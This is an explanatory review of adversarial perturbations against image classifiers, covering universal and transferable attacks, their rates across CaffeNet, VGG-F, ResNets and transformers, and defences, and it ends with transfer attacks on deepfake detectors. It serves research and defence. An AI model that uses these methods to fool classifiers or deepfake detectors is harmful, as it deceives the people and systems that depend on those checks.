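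Some photographs resist almost every universal perturbation. Zhang's group computed two perturbations separately on VGG-16. One left the labels of 1,282 images unchanged and the other left 1,307 unchanged, and 1,028 images were in both groups. Chance would give an overlap of about 34. The resistant photographs tended to have strong edges or repeating patterns, which may compete better with the perturbation's texture.

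### Newer methods without photographs

Much of the later work looks for a better substitute for photographs. Zhang's group used artificial "jigsaw" pictures, which have smooth areas, as real images do, and contain both coarse and fine patterns. They adjusted the perturbation so that adding it to a picture changed the network's logits as much as possible. The fooling rate on AlexNet was 91.1%, only slightly above the 89.5% with random noise images, but on GoogLeNet jigsaw pictures raised the rate from 48.7% to 87.6%.

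The same loss also works with very few real photographs. With random crops, flips and small rotations, 32 photographs were enough for a rate of 93.5% on VGG-16. The original algorithm reached 78.3% with 10,000 photographs.

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) use the perturbation itself in place of training images. They noticed that a network may give different labels to different parts of one perturbation. In their example, it labels the whole pattern "safe" but smaller regions "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They add noise to the current perturbation, cut out ten regions, enlarge them and use them as training images. They also rotate, rescale or shuffle these images, and give more weight to those the perturbation affects least.

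Most of the progress since the follow-up to Fast Feature Fool has been on deeper networks, as the fooling rates at a budget of 10 show:

| Network | Follow-up to Fast Feature Fool, with pixel range, 2018 | Lee and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet or AlexNet | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 96.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3% | 85.7% |

Lee and colleagues also list another image-free method from 2018, which had already reached 71.6% on VGG-16 and 60.7% on ResNet-152. On AlexNet, Lee's method trails *TRM-UAP* (2023), an image-free method that reaches 93.5%, and an earlier one that reaches 96.7%. But small differences in the AlexNet row mean little, because later papers often list CaffeNet results under AlexNet's name.

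The method is much less effective on vision transformers. Its perturbation had a fooling rate of 86.6% on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but only 9.5% on DeiT3, a transformer. The DeiT3 rate is lower than the rate for random noise on CaffeNet. Lee and colleagues point out that the loss was designed for convolution layers.

Zhang's group tried patterns that require neither photographs nor access to a network. Adding a checkerboard reduced the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks to 25.3%, whereas random noise left it at 67.3%. The limit on the perturbation was about 26 on the 0–255 scale, so people could probably see the checkerboard easily.

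Universal perturbations can also protect pictures from malicious editing. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes one that makes AI image editors respond to a picture as if it had the content of a different, chosen image. The method still works when the perturbation is computed from noise or jigsaw pictures instead of real photographs.

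### Retraining VGG-F on perturbed photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group tried to defend VGG-F by training it on images containing universal perturbations. They computed ten perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each photograph with a probability of one half. They scaled each added perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the network on that photograph, because a fixed size led to more overfitting.

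A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained VGG-F had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. This made VGG-F about as resistant as the ordinary VGG-16 and VGG-19, but it also made slightly more errors on unperturbed photographs. A second round of retraining, with ten new perturbations, gave a fooling rate of 80.0%, and further rounds did not lower it below 76.2%.

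The likely reason is that the network learned to resist ten particular perturbations, and the attacker could compute a new one. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) note in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* that defences trained against a fixed collection of perturbations tend to overfit to it. They report better results from two later approaches. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019) found that adversarial training is surprisingly effective against universal perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues (2020) treated training as a game in which one side improves a universal perturbation while the other adjusts the network's weights to resist it. Both approaches keep updating the perturbations as the network learns, whereas the VGG-F experiment updated them only between rounds.

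## How often perturbations carry over between CaffeNet, VGG-F and other networks

### First measurements on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements of transfer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They computed perturbations just large enough to make one network mislabel every training digit, then gave the altered digits to other networks. Two of these networks each had two hidden layers of sigmoid units (which output values between 0 and 1), with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The 200-unit network mislabelled 6.6% of the digits altered for the 100-unit network, and the 100-unit network mislabelled 20.3% of those altered for the 200-unit network. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either set of perturbations, caused no mistakes on either network.

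Both networks had labelled every unaltered training digit correctly, so the perturbations must have caused all of these mistakes. Other pairs in the experiment are harder to interpret. A linear classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered digits and 21.1% of the digits altered for the 100-unit network, so its error rate on the altered digits doesn't show that the perturbations transferred.

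Szegedy's group tested whether transfer depends on shared training data by splitting the 60,000 training digits into halves and training a network of the same design on each. One network mislabelled 5.9% of the test digits altered for the other, and the other mislabelled 8.2% of those altered for the first, compared with about 2% of unaltered digits. When the researchers enlarged all the perturbations to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, these rates rose to 43% and 27%. A third network had different layer sizes but was trained on the same half as one of the first two. The enlarged perturbations transferred between these two networks at rates of 98% and 96%. In this small test, sharing training digits mattered more for transfer than sharing layer sizes.

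Larger perturbations can transfer almost completely between networks trained in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged them into one classifier. A sign perturbation with ε = 0.25 computed on a single member made the combined classifier mislabel 87.9% of digits, compared with 91.1% for one computed on all twelve.

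### The rates for CaffeNet and VGG-F

Four papers give fooling rates for CaffeNet and VGG-F in both directions. All four used universal perturbations, a budget of 10 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so their figures are directly comparable.

| Method | VGG-F perturbation on VGG-F | VGG-F perturbation on CaffeNet | CaffeNet perturbation on CaffeNet | CaffeNet perturbation on VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
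| Original algorithm | 93.7% | 71.8% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool | 81.6% | 48.2% | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Follow-up, with pixel range | 91.9% | 59.9% | 87.0% | 66.0% |
| NAG, average | 94.1% | 81.3% | 96.4% | 79.3% |

Random noise under the same size limit changes about 13% of labels on either network. Even the least effective of these perturbations changed almost four times as many labels on a network that was not used to make it.

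A perturbation that often fools the network it was computed on may not fool another network as often. When computed on VGG-F, perturbations from the original algorithm and the follow-up to Fast Feature Fool have fooling rates less than two points apart on VGG-F but 12 points apart on CaffeNet. The two methods that transferred best, the original algorithm and NAG, both used 10,000 training photographs, while the other two used none to compute their perturbations.

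CaffeNet was the better source in three of the four comparisons. With NAG it was worse by two points, which is probably not meaningful. Mopuri and colleagues averaged NAG's transfer rates over ten perturbations, and the standard deviation on CaffeNet was 3.5 points. If perturbations from the original algorithm vary as much, the two-point difference for that algorithm could also be chance. The gaps of 8 and 6 points for the image-free methods are harder to attribute to chance, though each is based on only one perturbation per network.

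CaffeNet and VGG-F also learned from the same photographs. To test transfer between networks with different training data, Mopuri and Garg applied universal perturbations computed on CaffeNet to an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes from the Places-205 collection. The fooling rate fell by 30 points for the original algorithm's perturbation and by 19 points for the one from their own method, Fast Feature Fool. They count the smaller drop as an advantage, but the original algorithm started from a higher rate, and subtracting the drops leaves both at about 62% or 63%. That is lower than the original algorithm's 74.0% on VGG-F, as one would expect if shared training data help, but higher than Fast Feature Fool's 56.2%. The comparison is only rough because the scene network was tested on different images with 205 classes.

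### To and from deeper networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the original algorithm's perturbations on every pair of six networks. Each row of the table is a source network and each column is a receiving network, except the last column, which averages the rates on the five other networks.

| Source | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
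| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

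Perturbations transfer best between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ by only three layers, and a perturbation computed for one fools the other almost as often as it fools the original network. The perturbation computed for VGG-F changed 71.8% of labels on CaffeNet but only 42.1% on VGG-16.

The transfer rate also depends on direction. VGG-16's perturbation changed 63.4% of labels on VGG-F, 21 points more than VGG-F's did on VGG-16. This may be partly because VGG-F is more easily disturbed, since random noise changes 12.6% of its labels and 8.6% of VGG-16's. But VGG-16 must also be a better source, because GoogLeNet's perturbation was as effective on its own network as VGG-16's was, yet changed only 46.2% of labels on VGG-F.

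Results from the later methods complicate this picture:

| Source and method | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F, Fast Feature Fool | 38.6% | 39.3% | 39.2% | not tested |
| VGG-F, follow-up with pixel range | 52.2% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 40.7% |
| VGG-F, NAG | 64.2% | 52.9% | 55.4% | 47.7% |
| CaffeNet, Fast Feature Fool | 39.4% | 37.2% | 37.6% | not tested |
| CaffeNet, follow-up with pixel range | 49.4% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 38.6% |
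| CaffeNet, NAG | 66.7% | 50.4% | 55.1% | 48.6% |

The choice of method matters most for transfer between the two similar networks. From VGG-F to CaffeNet, the four methods' rates range from 48.2% to 81.3%, a spread of 33 points, compared with 14 points from VGG-F to VGG-16. The follow-up method did worse than the original algorithm on CaffeNet but nearly 10 points better on VGG-16.

With Fast Feature Fool, VGG-19 was the worst of five source networks instead of one of the best. Its perturbation changed an average of 36.7% of labels on the other four networks, compared with 44.4% for GoogLeNet's. Fast Feature Fool also changed only 43.6% of labels on VGG-19 itself, and a method presumably has to work on a network for that network to be a good source.

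For the same reason, a perturbation computed on another network sometimes fools a network more often than its own does. The follow-up method's perturbation for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 37.3% of images, while the perturbation Mopuri and colleagues had computed on VGG-F, which has 8 layers instead of 152, fooled it on 40.7%. Similarly, on MNIST, the network that Goodfellow's group trained adversarially mislabelled 17.9% of the digits altered to fool it and 19.6% of those altered to fool its ordinary counterpart.

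The same perturbations can affect CaffeNet and VGG-F differently, even though the two networks are similar. Perturbations that NAG generated for ResNet-50 changed 63.4% of labels on CaffeNet and 47.1% on VGG-F.

Differences in input size may affect all these rates. CaffeNet's input images are slightly larger than VGG-F's, so a perturbation for one has to be cropped, padded or resized to fit the other. Su and colleagues found that resizing altered images can make transfer much less successful. In their tests, they kept only the centre of images that were too large and put a white border around those that were too small.

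### How many images change on both networks

A fooling rate counts changed labels on one network at a time, so two fooling rates don't reveal whether the same images changed on both. They do set limits. If a perturbation changes a share a of labels on one network and a share b on the other, the share that changes on both must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The original algorithm's VGG-F perturbation changed the labels of 93.7% of images on VGG-F and 71.8% on CaffeNet. Between 65.5% and 71.8% of images therefore changed label on both networks, which is 69.9% to 76.6% of those that changed on VGG-F. The overlap is smallest if the 6.3% of images that kept their label on VGG-F all changed on CaffeNet (71.8 − 6.3 = 65.5).

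For the CaffeNet perturbation, the same calculation gives an overlap between 67.3% and 74.0%. The range is much wider for a weaker perturbation. Fast Feature Fool's VGG-F perturbation had rates of 81.6% and 48.2%, so the overlap could be between 29.8% and 48.2%.

If label changes on the two networks were unrelated, the expected overlap for the original VGG-F perturbation would be 0.937 × 0.718 = 67.3%, which is well inside the limits. We therefore can't tell from the published rates whether a photograph that changes label on VGG-F is more likely than others to change on CaffeNet. It probably is, because Zhang's group found that two different perturbations for VGG-16 failed to change the labels of mostly the same photographs, but that result concerns a single network.

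CaffeNet mislabels 42.6% of validation images without any perturbation, so a changed label isn't necessarily a new mistake. Even if all of those images were among the 71.8% whose label changed, the perturbation must still have turned a correct label into a wrong one for 71.8 − 42.6 = 29.2% of images. The true figure is between 29.2% and 57.4%, the share that CaffeNet normally labels correctly. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because it would be odd for the perturbation to change mainly the labels that were already wrong.

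### Fooling rates, error rates and transfer rates

Researchers measure transfer in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same experiment. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 photographs. The receiving network labelled 60 of the originals correctly, but mislabels 45 of those once they are perturbed. Of the 40 it had already mislabelled, 20 get a different wrong label, 5 get the correct label and 15 keep the same label.

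- The fooling rate counts changed labels: 45 + 20 + 5 = 70, or 70%.
- The error rate counts wrong labels: 45 + 20 + 15 = 80, or 80%.
- The transfer rate considers only the images that misled the source network. If there were 50 of these and the receiving network mislabels 45 of them, it is 90%.

Mopuri and colleagues prefer the fooling rate because it measures the change a perturbation causes, regardless of the network's original accuracy. A network that gave every photograph the same label would have a fooling rate of zero and an error rate close to 100%.

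*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports both error rates and transfer rates for the same networks. The researchers trained two copies of Inception v3, a 2015 network, on the same images, but with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. They used one copy to perturb 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16, and tested those images on the other.

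| Attack on the first copy | Transfer rate | Error rate on the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 56% | 52% |
| Repeated sign steps | 46% | 51% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

A single step is better than repeated steps by 10 points in transfer rate but by only one point in error rate. The gap in error rate is smaller because repeated steps make the source copy misclassify more images, and so produce more images that could transfer.

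In the last row, the error rate of 32% is more than double the transfer rate of 13%, but most of those errors were not caused by the attack. An Inception v3 network mislabels about 22% of images without any perturbation. The attack misled the source copy on nearly all of the other 78%, and 13% of those transferred, which adds about 10 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both copies mislabel the same unaltered images, which is only roughly true.

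None of these figures is directly comparable with the 71.8% for VGG-F and CaffeNet, because that rate includes changes from one wrong label to another and comes from a single perturbation used for all images.

### Perturbations made for single images

Image-specific perturbations also transfer if they are large enough. Liu and colleagues tested transfer between all pairs of five ImageNet networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets). They used 100 photographs that all five networks had labelled correctly, so any wrong label was caused by the perturbation. The table gives the range across pairs.

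| Change to the image | Root-mean-square change per value | Mislabelled by a network not used to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Small computed perturbation | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| Large computed perturbation | 22.5 to 23.8 | 61% to 95% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 14% to 33% |

The small perturbations fooled the source network on every photograph, as the large ones did, so a perturbation can always fool its source network yet rarely fool others. The large ones changed pixel values by more than twice the limit in the CaffeNet and VGG-F experiments, so the high rates in the middle row overstate how well less visible image-specific perturbations could transfer.

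Kurakin's group measured the effect of size more directly. When they raised the perturbation budget from 8 to 16, the number of images that misled the source copy grew by less than 1%, while the number that also misled the other copy grew by more than 20%. But enlarging a perturbation doesn't always make it transfer better for an individual image. Liu and colleagues shifted one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and tested it on ResNet-152. As they increased the step, ResNet-152's label became wrong, then correct, and switched back and forth again before staying wrong.

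An identical architecture doesn't ensure transfer. Kurakin's two copies of Inception v3 were trained on the same images, yet one-step perturbations transferred between them only 56% of the time. Replacing rectification with a smoother activation function barely changed the rate (58%), and on Inception v4, a deeper network in the same family, it was 47%. One-step perturbations transferred best to all of these networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods transfer less well because they overfit to the source network's weights.

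Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks, covering many more architectures. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best for all the attacks tested, which agrees with the averages for universal perturbations from the original algorithm. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because later designs developed from VGG's plain stack of convolution layers. They didn't test this, and Fast Feature Fool's poor results with VGG-19 show that the advantage depends on the method.

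Su's group also found that transfer differed greatly by direction. Perturbations made for VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but transfer the other way was poor. With the iterated sign method, transfer was close to 100% within the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families and often much lower between families. The group proposed identifying a hidden network's architecture by checking which family's perturbations fool it most. But the perturbations in these tests were very large, and the pattern is not reliable. In Liu's tests, ResNet-50 mislabelled 83% of the images altered for VGG-16, slightly more than the 79% and 82% it mislabelled of those altered for the two other ResNets.

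Su's percentages include failed attacks, so they are error rates in the sense above, not transfer rates. Liu's group used only images that every network labels correctly, but this rule excludes many images when there are many networks. Only 327 of Su's 1,000 images were labeled correctly by all 18 networks, and such images are probably easier than average.

### Chosen labels rarely carry over

A targeted perturbation made for one network can cause another to give either the label the attacker chose or some other wrong label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) separates these two cases. On ImageNet, the attacker's chosen label carries over far less often than a wrong label of any kind.

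Liu and colleagues assigned each of their 100 photographs a target label unrelated to its content. Perturbations computed on a single network always produced the target label on that network, but did so only 0% to 4% of the time on the other four. Enlarging the perturbations to a root-mean-square change of about 31 raised the maximum only to 5%. When the group computed each perturbation on four networks at once, with changes of about 30 per value, the share of images given the target label by the fifth network ranged from 11% for GoogLeNet to 46% for ResNet-50.

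The one-step sign method rarely produces a chosen label, even on its source network. Su's group measured success rates below 3%. A single step can reach only the few labels that lie along one direction from the original image. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels around their anemone fish photograph in a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient, and found at most 21 of the 1,000 classes on each of the five networks.

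Their test on Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, shows the same difference between causing any wrong label and causing a chosen one. They submitted 100 targeted images computed on VGG-16 and 100 computed on four networks together.

| Source | Labels unrelated to the true content | Labels close to the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

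The researchers judged by eye whether a label was unrelated to the picture or close to the target, since Clarifai's labels don't match ImageNet's.

### Whether the networks agree on the wrong label

Networks that fail on the same image may still give it different labels. Goodfellow's group tested this on MNIST by altering digits so that a maxout network mislabelled them, then running two simpler classifiers on them. A single-layer softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label for 54.6% of these digits, and a radial basis function network did so for 16.0%. Many of the remaining digits didn't mislead the simpler classifier. Among digits that misled both the maxout network and the simpler classifier, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time and the radial basis function network 54.3%. If wrong labels were random, two networks would agree about 11% of the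 time, because each digit has nine possible wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues altered photographs to fool VGG-16 and counted how often each pair of networks gave the same wrong label when both were wrong. VGG-16 agreed with the other four networks 17% to 23% of the time, and two ResNets agreed with each other 29% to 40% of the time. The lowest figure for any pair was 13%. Random agreement would be about 0.1%, because ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image.

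The random baseline of 0.1% makes this agreement look more remarkable than it is. Networks tend to confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, even on ordinary photographs, so two networks could often make the same mistake without responding to the perturbation in the same way. A better baseline would be their agreement on photographs with random noise strong enough to cause mistakes. Even at 40% agreement, the networks assign different labels in most of their shared failures, which fits with how rarely a chosen label transfers.

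Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call the two outcomes "same mistakes" and "different mistakes". They found that adversarial examples tend to cause the same mistake on both networks. Different mistakes still occurred at every perturbation size, even between similar networks. They used three image datasets with ten classes each, so their rates of agreement should be higher than on ImageNet.

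The fooling rates for CaffeNet and VGG-F don't show which label replaced the original. Universal perturbations push many photographs into a few dominant labels, so the two networks could assign the same new label to most images or almost none, depending on whether they share those labels.

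## Methods that raise transfer, and results on newer networks

Taking many small gradient steps makes a perturbation more effective on its source network but often less effective on others. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to alter 1,000 photographs within a perturbation budget of 16. Ten small steps misled ResNet-50 about twice as often as a single sign step, but VGG-16 mislabeled 36.5% of the images after ten steps and 54.6% after one.

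The usual explanation, which Kurakin's group also gave, is that repeated steps overfit the perturbation to the source network. Just as a network can learn quirks of its training images that new images lack, a perturbation can fit quirks of the source network that other networks lack. The first gradient partly reflects what the networks have in common, while later steps increasingly follow the fine detail of the source's own decision boundary.

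Perturbation size may also affect transfer. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to 16 only if the gradient keeps the same sign. If the gradient for some pixel value is positive in seven steps and negative in three, that value moves by only 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, whereas a single sign step moves it by the full 16. Repeated steps therefore tend to give smaller perturbations, which usually transfer less well. The benchmark results don't include average perturbation sizes, so we can't use them to separate the two causes.

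### Five ways to reduce overfitting

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

The division puts all the gradients on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the old total remains. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 5, then −2, then 4. Plain iteration moves the value up, down and up again. With momentum, the running totals are 5, 3 and 7, so the value moves up each time. In Wang's benchmark, momentum raised the error rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16, and from 7.5% to 14.5% on ViT, a vision transformer.

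*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar advantage for momentum with seven networks, including AlexNet. Momentum produced 535,775 successful transfers, compared with 173,542 for projected gradient descent with the same number of steps and the same budget of 38.

A second method averages the gradient over N points near the current image:

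ḡ = (1/N) · (∇ₓL(x + u₁, y) + … + ∇ₓL(x + u_N, y))

Each uᵢ is a small random shift. Averaging over these shifts tends to cancel out slopes that exist only at one exact point, leaving those that hold across the whole neighbourhood. The gradient relevance attack (GRA) combines this average with a penalty on pixel values whose gradient keeps changing sign. It reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. MEF, the most successful method of this type, searches for a flat peak, where the loss stays high all around the perturbed image. An image at a flat peak should transfer better because another network's loss may peak in a slightly different place.

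Attackers can also transform the image at random before computing each gradient. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form:

maximise E_T[ L(f(T(x + v)), y) ] subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

Here T is a random transformation, and E_T is the average over many such transformations. One early version resizes the image and pads its edges with probability p, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Others shift the image or divide its pixel values by 2, 4 or 8. A network that receives a resized image behaves like a slightly different network, so the attacker gets some of the benefit of several source networks while using only one. Resizing and padding, together with momentum, reached 71.0% on VGG-16 and 27.5% on ViT.

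Feature-based losses target a middle layer instead of the final label. The feature importance-aware attack, for example, solves

minimise w₁a₁(x + v) + w₂a₂(x + v) + …

where each aₖ is an activation in that layer and wₖ is its importance for the correct class. To estimate the importance, the attacker averages gradients over copies of the photograph with random parts masked out. The averaging is meant to pick out activations that respond to the object itself, which other networks are more likely to share. This attack did better than momentum alone on VGG-16 (71.2%) but slightly worse on ViT (12.6%), so disrupting a convolutional network's features doesn't necessarily disrupt a transformer's.

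The most direct remedy is to use K source networks at once:

maximise (1/K) · (L(f₁(x + v), y) + … + L(f_K(x + v), y))

A perturbation that raises the loss of several networks at once can't depend on features specific to one of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as sources. The average error rate on the nine other networks and defended systems in the benchmark was 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for the momentum method with ResNet-50 as the only source.

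### The strongest methods in the 2026 benchmark

The table gives error rates for the simplest methods, for GRA, and for the method with the highest average in each family. Swin is a second vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Plain iteration | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
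| Gradient averaging, GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 70.9% |
| Flat peaks, MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Random transformations, OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Feature-based loss, BFA | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Trained generator, LTP | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% |
| Retrained source network, DRA | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| Several sources, MBA | 99.8% | also a source | 53.7% | 82.1% |

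OPS draws on two of the five ideas by combining many kinds of transformation with random shifts of the perturbed image. DRA retrains the source network so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images.

These rates include clean error, the networks' mistakes on the original photographs. The benchmark results don't report clean error, but the rates for the weakest attacks give a rough upper limit. Unless plain iteration corrected some mistakes, ViT mislabelled at most 7.5% of the originals, so the perturbation accounts for at least 83 of OPS's 90.6 percentage points. The limit for VGG-16 is much looser, at 36.5%.

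### From convolutional networks to transformers

A vision transformer splits the image into patches and combines information across them, whereas a convolution layer combines information only within small neighbourhoods. This difference probably explains why perturbations from ResNet-50 transfer less well to ViT than to VGG-16. Visformer, a transformer that also contains convolution layers, is easier to fool than ViT. GRA reached 72.9% on Visformer and 46.3% on ViT.

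Perturbations can also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. With ViT as the source, a method that evens out the gradients passing through its layers reached success rates of 80.3% on VGG-16 and 57.9% on ResNet-50, compared with 75.1% on Swin, another transformer. Whether the source and target belong to the same broad family therefore matters less than how easily the target network is disturbed.

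In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer to transformers by adjusting a short code that represents the picture. Part of the image generator Stable Diffusion compresses the picture into this code and expands it again. Changes made this way tend to be smooth and broad instead of fine-grained. With ResNet-50 as the source, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on ViT, compared with 49.5% for the best of seven other attacks. With VGG-16 as the source, the rate was 93.7%, which fits earlier evidence that VGG networks are good sources.

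The researchers attribute the improvement to low-frequency changes, which different architectures may process more similarly than fine texture. Their attack also averages over random resizing and cropping, which improves transfer on its own. The comparison is also not quite equal, because their method penalises changes above 16 but doesn't forbid them.

### Defended networks

Wang and colleagues tested five defences, one of which is an adversarially trained network. HGD and NRP are networks designed to clean the image before classification. DiffPure is designed to do the same by adding noise and then removing it with an image generator. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

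| Method | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

Clean error distorts the first column, for the adversarially trained network, the most. Almost every weak attack scores close to 40% on this network, and no attack scores below 38.4%, so the network probably mislabels nearly that share of unaltered photographs. If so, GRA adds only about 10 points, OPS about 21 and DRA about 31. Adversarial training therefore resists transferred perturbations better than the raw scores suggest, though it also causes many errors on unaltered photographs. The cleaning methods HGD and DiffPure make few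 mistakes under plain iteration but offer little protection against OPS.

### Making another network give a chosen label

Targeted transfer has improved greatly since 2016, when perturbations computed on one network produced the attacker's chosen label on another at most 5% of the time. In Wang's 300-step targeted tests, the best method was L2T, which keeps adjusting its combination of image transformations. With ResNet-50 as the source, L2T produced the chosen label for 80.5% of images on VGG-16, 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin.

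These figures contain almost no clean error, because an ordinary mistake rarely matches the chosen label. The rates were much lower on most defended systems. L2T succeeded on 0.2% of images with adversarial training, 0.0% with randomised smoothing and 2.9% with DiffPure, but 86.8% with HGD.

OPS produced the chosen label for 45.2% of images on the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Every other targeted attack in the benchmark scored 0.3% or less on the adversarially trained network. Wang and colleagues don't explain this odd result, and it needs replication.

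### Why reported scores can mislead

Researchers often compare new attacks with weak older ones. Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based methods did worse than variance tuning, an earlier method that averages nearby gradients. Variance tuning had an average success rate of 52.7% across all 13 networks and defended systems, compared with 36.3% for the later AI-FGTM. Some papers on image transformations compared their methods only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

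Shaar and colleagues describe their 2026 attack as the state of the art, but the seven attacks they compared it with did not include OPS or DRA. In Wang's benchmark, both scored higher on ViT than the 71.3% that Shaar's group reports. The two groups used different photographs, so this doesn't settle which attack is best, but it makes Shaar's claim doubtful.

Rankings also depend on the source networks. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that its common weakness attack, with four ResNets and two adversarially trained networks as sources, outperformed competing attacks on 16 normally trained networks. With the four convolutional sources in Wang's benchmark, the same attack averaged 59.7%, below the 66.8% for simply combining the sources.

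Measured transfer rates also depend on which photographs are used. Ozbulak and colleagues took the 19,025 validation images that all seven of their networks labelled correctly, and drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. For the same pair of networks and the same attack, the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of about that size. At a transfer rate of 50%, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the highest and lowest rates among 10,000 samples should be about 12 points apart. Two papers that each used one such sample would usually report rates less than 5 points apart.

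A more serious risk is choosing images whose labels change unusually easily. About half of the 19,025 images changed label on at least one network when Ozbulak and colleagues just added random noise or changed the contrast, again within a budget of 38. Perturbations computed for these fragile images transferred far more often. Images also transferred more often when the two most probable classes had similar probabilities, with a correlation of 0.58 for projected gradient descent.

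Smaller differences between studies also make their results harder to compare. The developers of a popular software library have retrained their ResNets with stronger data augmentation, which made them harder to fool, so results for "ResNet-50" may refer to different weights. Some researchers test perturbed images without first saving them as ordinary image files, which would round the pixel values. Many of the best attacks also compute gradients for many copies of each image, so part of their advantage may come from the extra computation. Gu and colleagues use "fooling rate" for what others call the transfer rate.

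### Why averages over source networks understate the risk

An attacker can choose a source network whose adversarial examples transfer better than average. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much this choice matters for networks that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, covering every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Using each detector as the source, they altered 2,000 manipulated pictures with two attacks and a budget of 8, aiming to make other detectors classify the pictures as real. This produced 240,000 images.

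The first attack was AutoAttack, and the second was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that averages over small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Both almost always fooled the source detector. Averaged over all other sources, AutoAttack fooled a receiving detector on only 7.21% of pictures, and the second attack on 19.52%. The researchers counted only pictures that the receiving detector had classified correctly before the attack.

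The researchers then counted a picture as vulnerable if either attack, using any permitted source, produced a version that fooled the receiving detector. They excluded sources that had the same architecture as the receiver or whose training data contained all the receiver's manipulated training images. Even with these exclusions, 64.48% of pictures were vulnerable on average. The figure was 96.37% when they allowed every other detector as a source.

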